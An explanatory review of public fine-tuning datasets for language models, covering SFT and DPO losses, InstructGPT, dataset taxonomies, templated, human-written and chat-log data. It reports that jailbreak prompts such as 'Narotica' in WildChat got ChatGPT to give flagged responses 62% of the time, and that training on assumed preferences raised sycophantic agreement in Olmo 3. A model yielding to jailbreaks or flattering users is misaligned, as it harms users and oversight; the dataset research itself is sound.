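# Public fine-tuning datasets for large language models: how demonstration, comparison and generalist data are built, and what models learn from them

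## What does a language model learn from a fine-tuning dataset?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of general text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which continues text. Fine-tuning is the much shorter training that turns the base model into an assistant. A fine-tuning dataset contains prompts (things a user might ask), together with responses or some signal about which responses are good.

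"Public" here means that anyone can download the records. Companies often release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, but keep the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, calls such releases "open-weight" and reserves "fully open" for those that also publish the data. In November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, had released its fine-tuning data, according to *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024).

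### What a base model does with a question

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a user asking for the capital of France. A base model may just write the same question about Germany and then Italy, as if continuing a quiz. Lambert also compares real outputs from two models given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's largest base model of its generation, produced George W. Bush's name, then the governor of Florida, then a run of stray news items and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which was fine-tuned from that base model, produced two sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

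Both models had the fact, but the fine-tuned one differed in the form of its answer and in where the answer ended. More broadly, Lambert thinks fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities already present in the base model, though he thinks this fits light training recipes better than the heavy ones used for frontier models. In a small measurement on introspective prompts, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found the word "experience" in 15% of outputs from the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, and in 35% from the fine-tuned version. "Philosophy" rose from below the 9% noise floor to 34%. The increase in "experience" looks like amplification of an existing tendency, but the increase in "philosophy" could just as easily be something new. The two versions also received differently formatted prompts, which may account for part of the gap.

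The distinction between base and fine-tuned models has also become less clear. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested whether base models answer a question or merely continue it, and found that the Qwen2.5 base models answered every time, without any special formatting. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the paper describes it as nearly a pure base model. Base models can acquire assistant-like behaviour when developers add instruction data and written-out reasoning to the last part of pre-training, as Olmo 3's developers deliberately did. In a trial at equal size, the mix with this material averaged 50.7 across their base-model tests, compared with 48.8 without it. So when a fine-tuned model does something its dataset demonstrates, the dataset may not be the only cause.

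### One prompt, several kinds of record

*Investigating Public Fine-Tuning Datasets* (Ma, Li and Shang, 2024) sorts public datasets into demonstration, comparison and generalist collections. The table shows an example record of each type for the same prompt, plus a fourth type that recent training recipes have added. The records are invented, and the gushing opener is deliberate.

| Kind of data | Prompt (user role) | Response (assistant role) | Other fields |
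|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | What is the capital of France? | Great question! The capital of France is Paris. | none needed |
| Comparison | the same | Chosen: Great question! The capital of France is Paris. Rejected: Great question! The capital of France is Lyon. | the label saying which is better |
| Generalist mixture | the same | as in either row above | often the name of the source dataset; neighbouring records might hold algebra or Python |
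| Verifiable reward | the same | none; the model writes its own during training | the known answer, Paris |

Before training, software called a chat template converts each record into one string of tokens. It puts a special marker and the word "user" before the prompt and another marker after it. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and an end marker. When the model is in use, the string stops after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates tokens until it produces the end marker. Many templates also allow a system role for standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

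These markers mean little to a model that has not been trained on them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. Ettinger and colleagues tried introducing the markers in the late pre-training data, and the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The score fell because the model emitted markers in the middle of its answers, which the grading software could not parse, and not because its arithmetic had collapsed. With the same template written in ordinary text, the model scored 46.02. They decided to leave the markers for fine-tuning.

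### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the given response. For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each response token after the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the pre-training loss with one change: the sum usually leaves out the prompt tokens, so that the model learns to write responses and not to predict what users type. For longer conversations Lambert describes two conventions. Some developers count only the last assistant response, others count every assistant response and leave out just the user's turns.

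Suppose (the numbers are made up) that the model gives "Great" a probability of 0.01 as the first word of its response, and later gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9. The first word contributes 4.6 to the loss and the second 0.1. Training on this record therefore mostly makes the opener more likely, since the model already gave the fact a high probability. This is one reason why fine-tuning on ordinary questions changes a model's manner so quickly. In a training exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a one-billion-parameter base model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers before fine-tuning. After a few hundred steps on No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 human-written examples, it gives concise answers and stops cleanly.

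The loss is calculated the same way whether a person or a model wrote the response. Training a student model on the outputs of another model, the teacher, is called distillation. The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's phrasing and mistakes along with everything else in the responses.

### Learning from comparisons

Comparison data can train a language model by way of a reward model, a second network that gives any response to a prompt a single score, $r(x, y)$. Developers usually build it from a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

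$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one response scores one point higher than another, the probability that it is preferred is 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

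Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the best possible solution to the penalised problem has a known form. Turned around, that form expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

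Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

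At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose that after some training, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), about 0.554. The update also weights each pair, and the weight shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.5 at the start to about 0.43 here. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate.

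If the values are −1 and −4 instead of +2 and −1, the margin is still 0.3 and the loss still 0.554, even though the chosen response has become less likely. Lambert describes DPO runs in which the probabilities of both responses fall, with that of the rejected response falling further. The lost probability must shift to other responses, possibly ones that aren't in the dataset, and the practical effect of this is still poorly understood.

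### The flaw both responses share

SFT and DPO treat the record about Paris very differently. SFT raises the probability of the whole response, "Great question!" included. DPO compares two responses that are identical up to the last word, and the shared words contribute equal amounts to both log-ratios, so they cancel exactly. The only direct pressure is towards "Paris" and away from "Lyon". (The opener may still shift a little, since all of a model's outputs depend on the same weights.)

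A demonstration therefore has to be good throughout, while a comparison pair can be useful even if both responses are mediocre, as long as they differ in the right way. But if the chosen response alone had opened with "Great question!", DPO would have made that opener more likely, whether or not the person choosing cared about it. The loss moves the model towards whatever tends to separate chosen responses from rejected ones. This supports a narrower claim than the one Ma and colleagues make, that comparison data brings a model's thinking closer to human reasoning.

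For some prompts, a program can check the response, so nobody has to compare responses. The program runs the response's code against a test suite, or matches its final number against a known answer, and gives a fixed reward, called a verifiable reward, if the check passes. The dataset needs only prompts and a means of checking, because the model generates the responses itself. A check on the final answer does not grade the rest of the response. In the eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, a stage of this training raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6.

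### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, its 2020 base model, into the InstructGPT models. Later datasets copied this recipe or reacted against it. OpenAI published the procedure and dataset sizes but not the data itself, so the InstructGPT data is not a public dataset in the sense used here.

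About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, labelled the data. To be selected, they had to agree with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses, and write good answers to some delicate prompts. The labellers wrote the first prompts themselves, because few people were sending instructions to a base model at the time. Most of the prompts for the later stages came from customers trying earlier InstructGPT models in OpenAI's web interface, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed.

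The work then ran in three stages.

1. Labellers wrote responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The training set had 12,725 prompts, 11,295 of them from labellers and 1,430 from customers. The labellers' share overstates the writing involved, since the researchers built several records out of one instruction by varying the worked examples inside it. The responses were short, too: the median for contractor-written prompts was 18 tokens.
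2. For another 33,207 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine model responses from best to worst. Four responses give six pairs and nine give 36, so the number of comparisons was roughly ten times the number of prompts. These trained the reward model, which itself started from the SFT model.
3. The SFT model generated responses to 31,144 customer prompts with no human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained it towards higher scores from the reward model.

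The second and third stages can repeat with new comparisons of the improved model's outputs, though most of the comparisons in InstructGPT used outputs from SFT models.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The SFT model, trained only on the labellers' demonstrations, did much better than GPT-3, and the full procedure improved on it further. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of existing academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Both models did slightly worse than the SFT model. The researchers attribute this partly to subject matter, since classification and question answering made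 up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The comparisons recorded what a particular group of labellers, following particular instructions, judged to be better. Two labellers agreed on which of two responses was better 72.6% of the time. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Other labellers partly shared the group's preferences. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those inside it.

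Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 in three stages, and Ettinger and colleagues did the same for Olmo 3. Both teams started with SFT, as in InstructGPT, then used DPO in place of InstructGPT's reward model and PPO, and added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the third stage. According to Lambert, by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models (more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and distilling them into one final model, using responses that the final model itself generates.

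## How are public fine-tuning datasets classified?

Ma and colleagues classify fine-tuning datasets by modality and by purpose. A dataset's modality is either text alone or text with images. The three purpose classes are demonstration, comparison and generalist, the last being for projects that merge many datasets into one.

The terms "demonstration" and "comparison" come from the InstructGPT paper, which uses them for the data in two stages of training. "Generalist" comes from the name of one collection, the Open Instruction Generalist (OIG). Some datasets contain both demonstrations and preference labels, and others have records that can each be used for both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training. Ma and colleagues classify both kinds of dataset as comparison data, so a dataset in that class may contain a lot of demonstration data.

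They also divide the history of these datasets into two generations, before and after InstructGPT. In the first, researchers made collections of academic tasks such as FLAN and T0. After InstructGPT, datasets moved towards the more natural requests that people make of an assistant. People wrote much of this data at first, and models later wrote more of it. The older material stayed in use after the new methods arrived. In late 2025, Ettinger and colleagues drew 19,660 prompts from FLAN for one of Olmo 3's comparison sets.

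### Who wrote the prompt, and who wrote the response?

Ma and colleagues divide demonstration datasets into generated and augmented ones. Generated datasets contain new records, while augmented datasets are made by filtering, merging or reformatting records from public datasets. In borderline cases, they count a dataset as augmented if both the prompt and the response come from a public dataset, and as generated if an existing prompt is used to produce new data. Of the 23 demonstration datasets in their table, 19 are generated and four are augmented.

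Generated data is further divided by whether people or models write it. Human-written data includes requests that users type into a deployed model, conversations that users post online, and crowdsourced data, where a company or project divides the work among many people. Many pipelines for model-written data are based on Self-Instruct, in which a model starts from a small set of hand-written tasks and produces new ones with answers. Some pipelines extend this to conversations. For UltraChat, one copy of ChatGPT wrote the user's turns and another wrote the assistant's.

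Combining the two sides gives three pairings of prompt and response:

- **Human–human:** employees of the software company Databricks wrote both the prompts and the responses in databricks-dolly-15k.
- **Human–model:** ShareGPT90K consists of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and then shared.
- **Model–model:** an OpenAI model wrote both sides of Alpaca, a dataset from Stanford.

Comparison data needs a further step, because people or a model must annotate preferences after the responses are prepared. Ma and colleagues therefore place comparison datasets on a chart, with how the responses were prepared on the horizontal axis and how the preferences were annotated on the vertical axis. Anthropic's HH-RLHF combines model responses with human preferences. In SHP, both come from people, since the responses are replies on the forum site Reddit and the preferences are based on readers'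 votes. In UltraFeedback, models generated the responses and annotated the preferences.

For data with images, the review covers only image-and-text datasets and describes two ways of building them. Most start from an existing computer-vision dataset. For LLaVA-Instruct-150K, for instance, a text-only GPT-4 wrote instruction data from captions and object positions in COCO, an image dataset, without seeing the pictures. StableLLaVA was instead built from scratch, with one model generating the images and ChatGPT the dialogue. Ma and colleagues do not sort these datasets into demonstration, comparison and generalist, so in practice they classify only text datasets by purpose.

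### A survey that sorts by construction method

*Datasets for Large Language Models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) has a much broader scope, covering 444 datasets that range from pre-training text to evaluation tests. Its fine-tuning data falls into two groups, instruction datasets and preference datasets, which correspond roughly to demonstration and comparison data. The paper has no generalist class.

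One classification sorts instruction datasets by how they were built. People may write the data, models may generate it, or developers may collect and improve existing datasets. Of the 103 instruction datasets covered, 22 combine several methods. Generating data with models is the most common method, followed by collecting and improving existing datasets.

They classify the 16 preference datasets they count by the form of the preference: a vote for one response, a ranking of several, a numerical score, or something else. The last group includes PRM800K, for which people judged whether each step of a model's solutions to maths problems was correct, so its labels do not really compare anything.

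The table gives ten datasets with their place in each scheme.

| Dataset | Contents | Ma and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| databricks-dolly-15k | Prompts and responses by Databricks employees | Demonstration: generated, human–human | Instruction: human |
| ShareGPT90K | ChatGPT conversations that users shared | Demonstration: generated, human–model | Instruction: model |
| Alpaca | Prompts and responses by an OpenAI model | Demonstration: generated, model–model | Instruction: model |
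| Alpaca-GPT4 | Alpaca's prompts with new responses by GPT-4 | Demonstration: generated, model–model | Instruction: collected and model |
| Open-Platypus | About 25,000 instructions selected from existing datasets | Demonstration: augmented | Instruction: collected |
| HH-RLHF | Pairs of model responses with crowdworkers' choices | Comparison: human labels | Preference: human vote |
| SHP | Pairs of Reddit replies with readers' votes | Comparison: forum votes | Preference: human vote |
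| UltraFeedback | Four model responses per prompt, with a model's scores | Comparison: model labels | Preference: model score |
| OASST1 | Volunteers' conversations with ranked replies | Comparison: human labels | Instruction: human (a derived version is under preference) |
| OIG | Records from 30 datasets in conversation form | Generalist | Instruction: collected |

Each scheme leaves out information that the other includes. Liu and colleagues label ShareGPT90K as model-made, although users wrote the prompts. Ma and colleagues label Alpaca-GPT4 as model–model, which is accurate but doesn't show that its prompts were reused from an earlier dataset.

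The larger survey also contains a model–human dataset, a pairing that the three groups above leave out. In ProsocialDialog, GPT-3 produced the prompts and people wrote the responses. The chart of comparison data has no datasets that pair human-written responses with a model's preferences, and the survey does not seem to contain any either. In all four of the preference datasets where Liu and colleagues list a model as the judge, models also wrote the responses.

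### Datasets that do not fit

OASST1 contains several kinds of data. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe it in *OpenAssistant Conversations* as a collection of trees that volunteers built message by message. Each tree starts with a prompt, and several people can reply to the same message. Any path down from the prompt is a conversation that can be used for SFT. Volunteers also ranked the assistant replies to a given message, so any two of those replies form a preference pair. The dataset also includes 461,292 ratings of individual messages for qualities such as humour and helpfulness.

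However, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees have none of this structure, because they consist of one prompt that nobody had answered yet. "Comparison" describes the ranked replies well but the rest of the data poorly. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by listing OASST1 as instruction data and a version made from its rankings as preference data. This shows more clearly what a developer would train on, but it makes one collection effort look like two.

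MathInstruct is hard to classify as either generated or augmented. In *MAmmoTH*, Yue, Qu and colleagues (2023) compiled about 260,000 maths problems and solutions from 13 datasets, and for six of these they had GPT-4 write new reasoning. Mostly they kept an existing question and asked for a step-by-step explanation or a program that computes the answer. Ma and colleagues count a new response to an old prompt as generation, and they classify Alpaca-GPT4 that way, but they list MathInstruct as augmented.

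The sizes Yue and colleagues give for the parts make this look less like a mistake. The six new parts add up to about 34,000 records, or 13% of the total. For the other 87%, the questions and the reasoning both came from earlier datasets, so "augmented" is right for most of MathInstruct and wrong for a sizeable minority. Any single label would have this problem, because the records were made in different ways. A combined label works better, such as the "collected and model" that Liu and colleagues use for OpenMathInstruct-1, a similar dataset in which a model wrote new solutions to existing maths questions.

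Preference pairs can also be made without a human or model comparing the responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired a response from a small model with one from an even smaller model and assumed that the larger model's response was better. Ettinger and colleagues made 200,000 pairs for Olmo 3 on the same principle. The labels are guesses based on model size, so they are neither human nor model annotations. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller model may occasionally give the better response.

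Medical-rlhf contains 4,000 Chinese medical examples, each with a doctor's reply as the chosen response and a model's reply as the rejected one. Liu and colleagues classified it as "other" and objected that this way of separating good answers from bad was too absolute.

These are still comparison data, because each record has a chosen and a rejected response, and DPO handles it like any other pair. The chart only needs a third position on its annotation axis, for preferences that the developers assumed. Some datasets would then occupy two positions. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), one DPO dataset for Olmo 3 includes 125,000 pairs with assumed preferences and 125,000 that a GPT model judged. The distinction matters because, in the seven-billion-parameter model, training on the assumed preferences alone led to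 more sycophantic agreement (siding with the user to please them) than training on the judged pairs alone.

Ma and colleagues state that every fine-tuning dataset contains demonstration data, comparison data or both, but a set of prompts with automatic checkers may contain neither. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the prompt set of this kind used for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. It combines the training problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems, with prompts for which a program can check whether a response follows the instructions.

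The classification has had this gap from the start. Ma and colleagues borrowed the names of InstructGPT's demonstration and comparison datasets but made no class for the unlabelled customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. Verifiable-reward datasets differ from those prompts in that they include a way to check the model's answers.

Even here the categories overlap a little. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning set for its reasoning models has 104,869 prompts, about a fifth of which are general chat. A program can't check whether a chat response is good, so Ettinger and colleagues used a language model to judge the responses to those prompts.

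### Training signal and assembly

The boundary between generalist and demonstration datasets is also unclear. Yue and colleagues built MathInstruct from 13 datasets, and OIG was built in much the same way from 30, but Ma and colleagues classify MathInstruct as a demonstration dataset and OIG as a generalist one.

Breadth of purpose doesn't seem to fully explain which datasets Ma and colleagues class as generalist. It could explain why OIG, which is meant to train a general assistant, is in the class and MathInstruct, which covers only mathematics, is not. But they class Firefly, a Chinese dataset, as augmented demonstration data, even though it is broad and drawn from many sources. Its maker combined material for 23 language tasks and added new ones on Chinese culture.

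It makes more sense to treat "generalist" as a description of how someone assembled a dataset. "Demonstration" and "comparison" describe the training signal, what a record gives the model to learn from. A dataset can then have both kinds of label, and every generalist dataset must, because the review's definition requires it to contain demonstration or comparison data.

Dolci Think, the collection that Ettinger and colleagues released for Olmo 3's reasoning models, shows the two properties varying separately. It has three parts, all broad mixtures:

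- The SFT part has about 2.27 million demonstrations in the version for the smaller model, with prompts from 16 sources.
- The DPO part has 200,000 preference pairs, with prompts from 21 sources.
- The reinforcement learning part draws its 104,869 prompts from 13 sources.

WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, supplied prompts to all three parts. A developer could not tell from the label "generalist" which training method each part was for, although the label would be accurate for all of them.

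The source of a record also doesn't determine its signal. MathInstruct pairs problems from GSM8K with worked solutions for a model to copy, while OLMo 2's reinforcement learning data uses problems from the same training set as prompts, with an automatic check on the model's own answers. Similarly, a preference pair becomes a demonstration if a developer discards the rejected response. This choice can determine whether the data helps, since Geng and colleagues found pairs that improved a model under DPO even though SFT on the chosen responses made it worse.

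From here on, "demonstration", "comparison" and "verifiable reward" describe the signal in a dataset's records, and "generalist mixture" describes how the dataset was assembled, so Dolci Think's DPO part is a generalist mixture of comparison data. "Comparison data" includes pairs in which one response is only assumed to be better. When a release contains several signals, as OASST1 does, the label applies to the part a developer trains on. Prompts with neither a response nor a checker are called prompt sets.

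## How do people supply demonstrations?

People have supplied demonstrations by putting templates around datasets they had already labelled, by writing them for pay or as volunteers, and by chatting with deployed models. In these chats, people write only the prompts and the model writes the responses.

### Templates over older datasets

By 2021, researchers in language processing had built hundreds of labelled datasets, each for a narrow task such as translation or judging whether a review is favourable. A template turns a record from such a dataset into a prompt and a response. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes templates as functions that map a record to text. The table shows three templates applied to an invented record with the text "A slow start, but the last act is superb" and the label 1, meaning positive.

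| Template | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Is this film review positive or negative? "A slow start, but the last act is superb." Options: positive, negative | positive |
| Reworded question | Someone wrote: "A slow start, but the last act is superb." Did they like the film? | yes |
| Task turned round | Write a positive film review. | A slow start, but the last act is superb. |

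In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built FLAN from 62 datasets. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, and picked a template at random for each record. They took at most 30,000 records from any one dataset so that the large ones wouldn't dominate.

The responses are short because a template can only fill them from the record, which often holds just a label or a phrase. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets tend to cover tasks that software can score, such as classification. Wei and colleagues reinforced the short format by listing the permitted answers after each classification prompt, since a model could otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes". The end marker comes right after the label, so training also makes the model more likely to stop there.

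Templates are cheap for the amount of data they produce. FLAN needed about 620 of them, and the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), the collection behind the T0 models, had 2,073 for 177 datasets. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, estimate that these gave 4.4 million and 12 million training examples respectively. Natural Instructions had 61 tasks with instructions written by people, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and its successor, Super-NaturalInstructions, expanded to 1,613 tasks and about 5 million examples in several languages. Longpre and colleagues merged most of this material into Flan 2022, which has 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples. (Each project defines a "task" differently, so the counts are only roughly comparable.)

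### What templated data does to a model

Wei and colleagues started with a 137-billion-parameter base model that could not follow these prompts. When they asked it to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". They sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task and tested each type on a model whose training had left out that group. With no worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

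Much of the improvement came from the instructions. Average performance on four held-out types of task was 55.2 when the training records included instructions and 37.3 when they had only inputs and outputs. Using up to four datasets for each type of task instead of one improved performance by almost 10%, while using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference.

Longpre and colleagues removed ingredients from Flan 2022 one at a time and retrained T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model. With the full collection, the model scored 50.3 on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning across 57 subjects. It scored 47.5 without written-out reasoning, 47.3 without prompts that contain worked examples, 45.4 without tuned proportions between sources, and 41.7 without the turned-round tasks. This last drop, the largest, fits the earlier result on templates, since turning a question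 round, unlike rewording it, gives the model a new task.

Training on more tasks doesn't always produce a better model. The same model scored 46.1 after training on P3 but only 35.6 after training on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has far more tasks. Longpre and colleagues say its unusual input format may be one reason. Instruction data doesn't seem to harm small models in general. Wei and colleagues found that it harmed models of eight billion parameters or fewer on unfamiliar tasks, but Longpre and colleagues later found that performance on held-out tasks kept improving as tasks were added, up to all 1,836, for every size of T5 except the smallest.

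These tests mostly call for short answers, which is what templated data contains. Ouyang and colleagues used requests from OpenAI's customers to test models trained on the same kind of data, and the models did much worse. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN 78% of the time, and to the T0 version 79% of the time. InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning, so their plain SFT model is a fairer comparison. The FLAN version beat that model 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%. Both were about as good as the original GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. Ouyang and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the inputs as well as the mismatch in subject matter, and suggest that the broadest assistant would be trained on both templated data and customers' requests.

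### Employees and contractors

People can write the kinds of prompts an assistant should handle, along with responses to them. Databricks had its own staff write the 15,011 records of databricks-dolly-15k in 2023, and ran a contest with rewards for the 20 best contributors, according to Ma and colleagues. Skilled annotators wrote the roughly 10,000 examples in No Robots, following a design based on InstructGPT's.

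Paying people to write demonstrations is expensive, which keeps these datasets small. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that human preference data costs $1.30 to $1.55 per record in labour, based on crowdworker payments of at least $60,000 for an earlier dataset. An equivalent record from open-weight models cost them between one and two cents. Models usually write the responses in preference data, so a demonstration that a person writes from scratch presumably costs more than $1.30.

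Paid writers also have to imagine what a user would want. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a weakness of both Dolly and OASST1, because simulated requests differ from real ones. Dolly's writers all worked for one software company, which narrows the range of requests further.

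A newer problem is that paid writers can use a chatbot to do the work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-generated answers to an open-ended survey question. The model-generated answers had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for people, covered more themes, and were much more similar to one another in meaning. Answering a survey is different from writing demonstrations, but the incentive to use a chatbot is similar, so a dataset collected today could contain a lot of model-generated text labeled "human-written".

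### Volunteers

More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and ranked the messages in OASST1's conversation trees through a public website. A developer who wants only the better demonstrations can keep the paths with the highest-ranked replies.

Volunteers write in the languages they speak, so the mix of languages in OASST1 reflects who contributed rather than how many people speak each language. Spanish makes up 17.6% of the turns in its conversations and Chinese only 4.1%.

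Aya, a project led by Cohere's non-profit research lab, recruited volunteers for the languages they spoke. About 3,000 people wrote and edited prompts and responses in 65 languages. The dataset, published in 2024, has roughly 204,000 records. A much larger companion collection relies on templates and machine translation.

An experiment by Ma, Mizuki and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning data can add only so much in a new language. They translated English prompts into Japanese and had models write the responses. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this data followed Japanese instructions well but remained weak on topics such as Japanese history and social manners. It improved on these only with further pre-training on Japanese text. Since the prompts began as English, the experiment doesn't show whether examples written by native speakers, like Aya's, would have worked better.

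### Logs of real conversations

ShareGPT was a website where people uploaded ChatGPT conversations they found interesting. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, was fine-tuned on these conversations. Users chose what to share, so the collection leaves out most dull or embarrassing exchanges.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected every conversation from a public website that offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without requiring an account. Users first had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirm in a second window that it might be published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the site gathered 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. The researchers paid for access to the models, and the GPT-4 service shut down from July to October 2023 for lack of budget.

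The table compares four collections, using figures from Zhao and colleagues. Lengths are averages in tokens, and the last column shows the share of user turns that OpenAI's moderation software flagged.

| Collection | Conversations | Prompt length | Response length | Languages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15,011 | 110 | 91 | 1 | 0.00% |
| OASST1 | 46,283 | 33 | 212 | 11 | 0.53% |
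| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 94 | 348 | 41 | 0.16% |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 296 | 441 | 68 | 6.05% |

People wrote the responses in Dolly and OASST1, and they are much shorter than ChatGPT's in the other two.

To protect privacy, Zhao and colleagues used software to strip names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from WildChat's text in ten languages. They replaced IP addresses with scrambled codes and gave locations only down to the state. They also redact data when a user asks. They concluded that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to a person, which now looks too confident. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that later studies found sensitive data still in the release. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) linked conversations that seemed to come from one user across several IP addresses, although it did not try to identify anyone. Users can also consent only for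 themselves, not for other people whose details they paste into a chat.

The site's users were skewed toward certain groups. Its host, Hugging Face, mainly serves people who work with software, and links on Reddit brought in more users from particular communities. Zhao and colleagues worried that these users would ask too many coding questions, but in a sample of English conversations only 6.7% were about coding, while 61.9% asked for creative writing or similar help. About 22% of all conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China.

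Free and anonymous access also attracts people with requests they wouldn't make elsewhere, as *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns. When Zhao and colleagues added a second toxicity detector, at least one of the two detectors flagged 10.5% of user turns. Most of the material OpenAI's software flagged was sexual. Some users pasted prompts designed to get round ChatGPT's restrictions. One, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times from 211 users, and ChatGPT gave a flagged response 62% of the time. SFT on the raw logs would train a model to copy those responses too.

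A small number of heavy users can dominate a dataset of chat logs. WildChat-4.8M, a later, larger release of WildChat, includes 3.2 million conversations after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks or had unusually heavy use, which removed 677,000 conversations. It also dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the large spikes in activity that did not look like conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with about a million English conversations from the same release, after removing exact duplicates and any overlap with the first WildChat. A filter for repeated phrasing reduced these to 247,830.

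Even so, the raw data trains a decent chatbot. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an early version of WildChat, using the same training settings as Vicuna. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, their model averaged 6.35 and Vicuna 6.13, both far behind GPT-3.5 at 7.94. In direct comparisons with Vicuna, their model won 31% of the time, lost 20% and tied the rest.

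### Human and model responses to the same prompts

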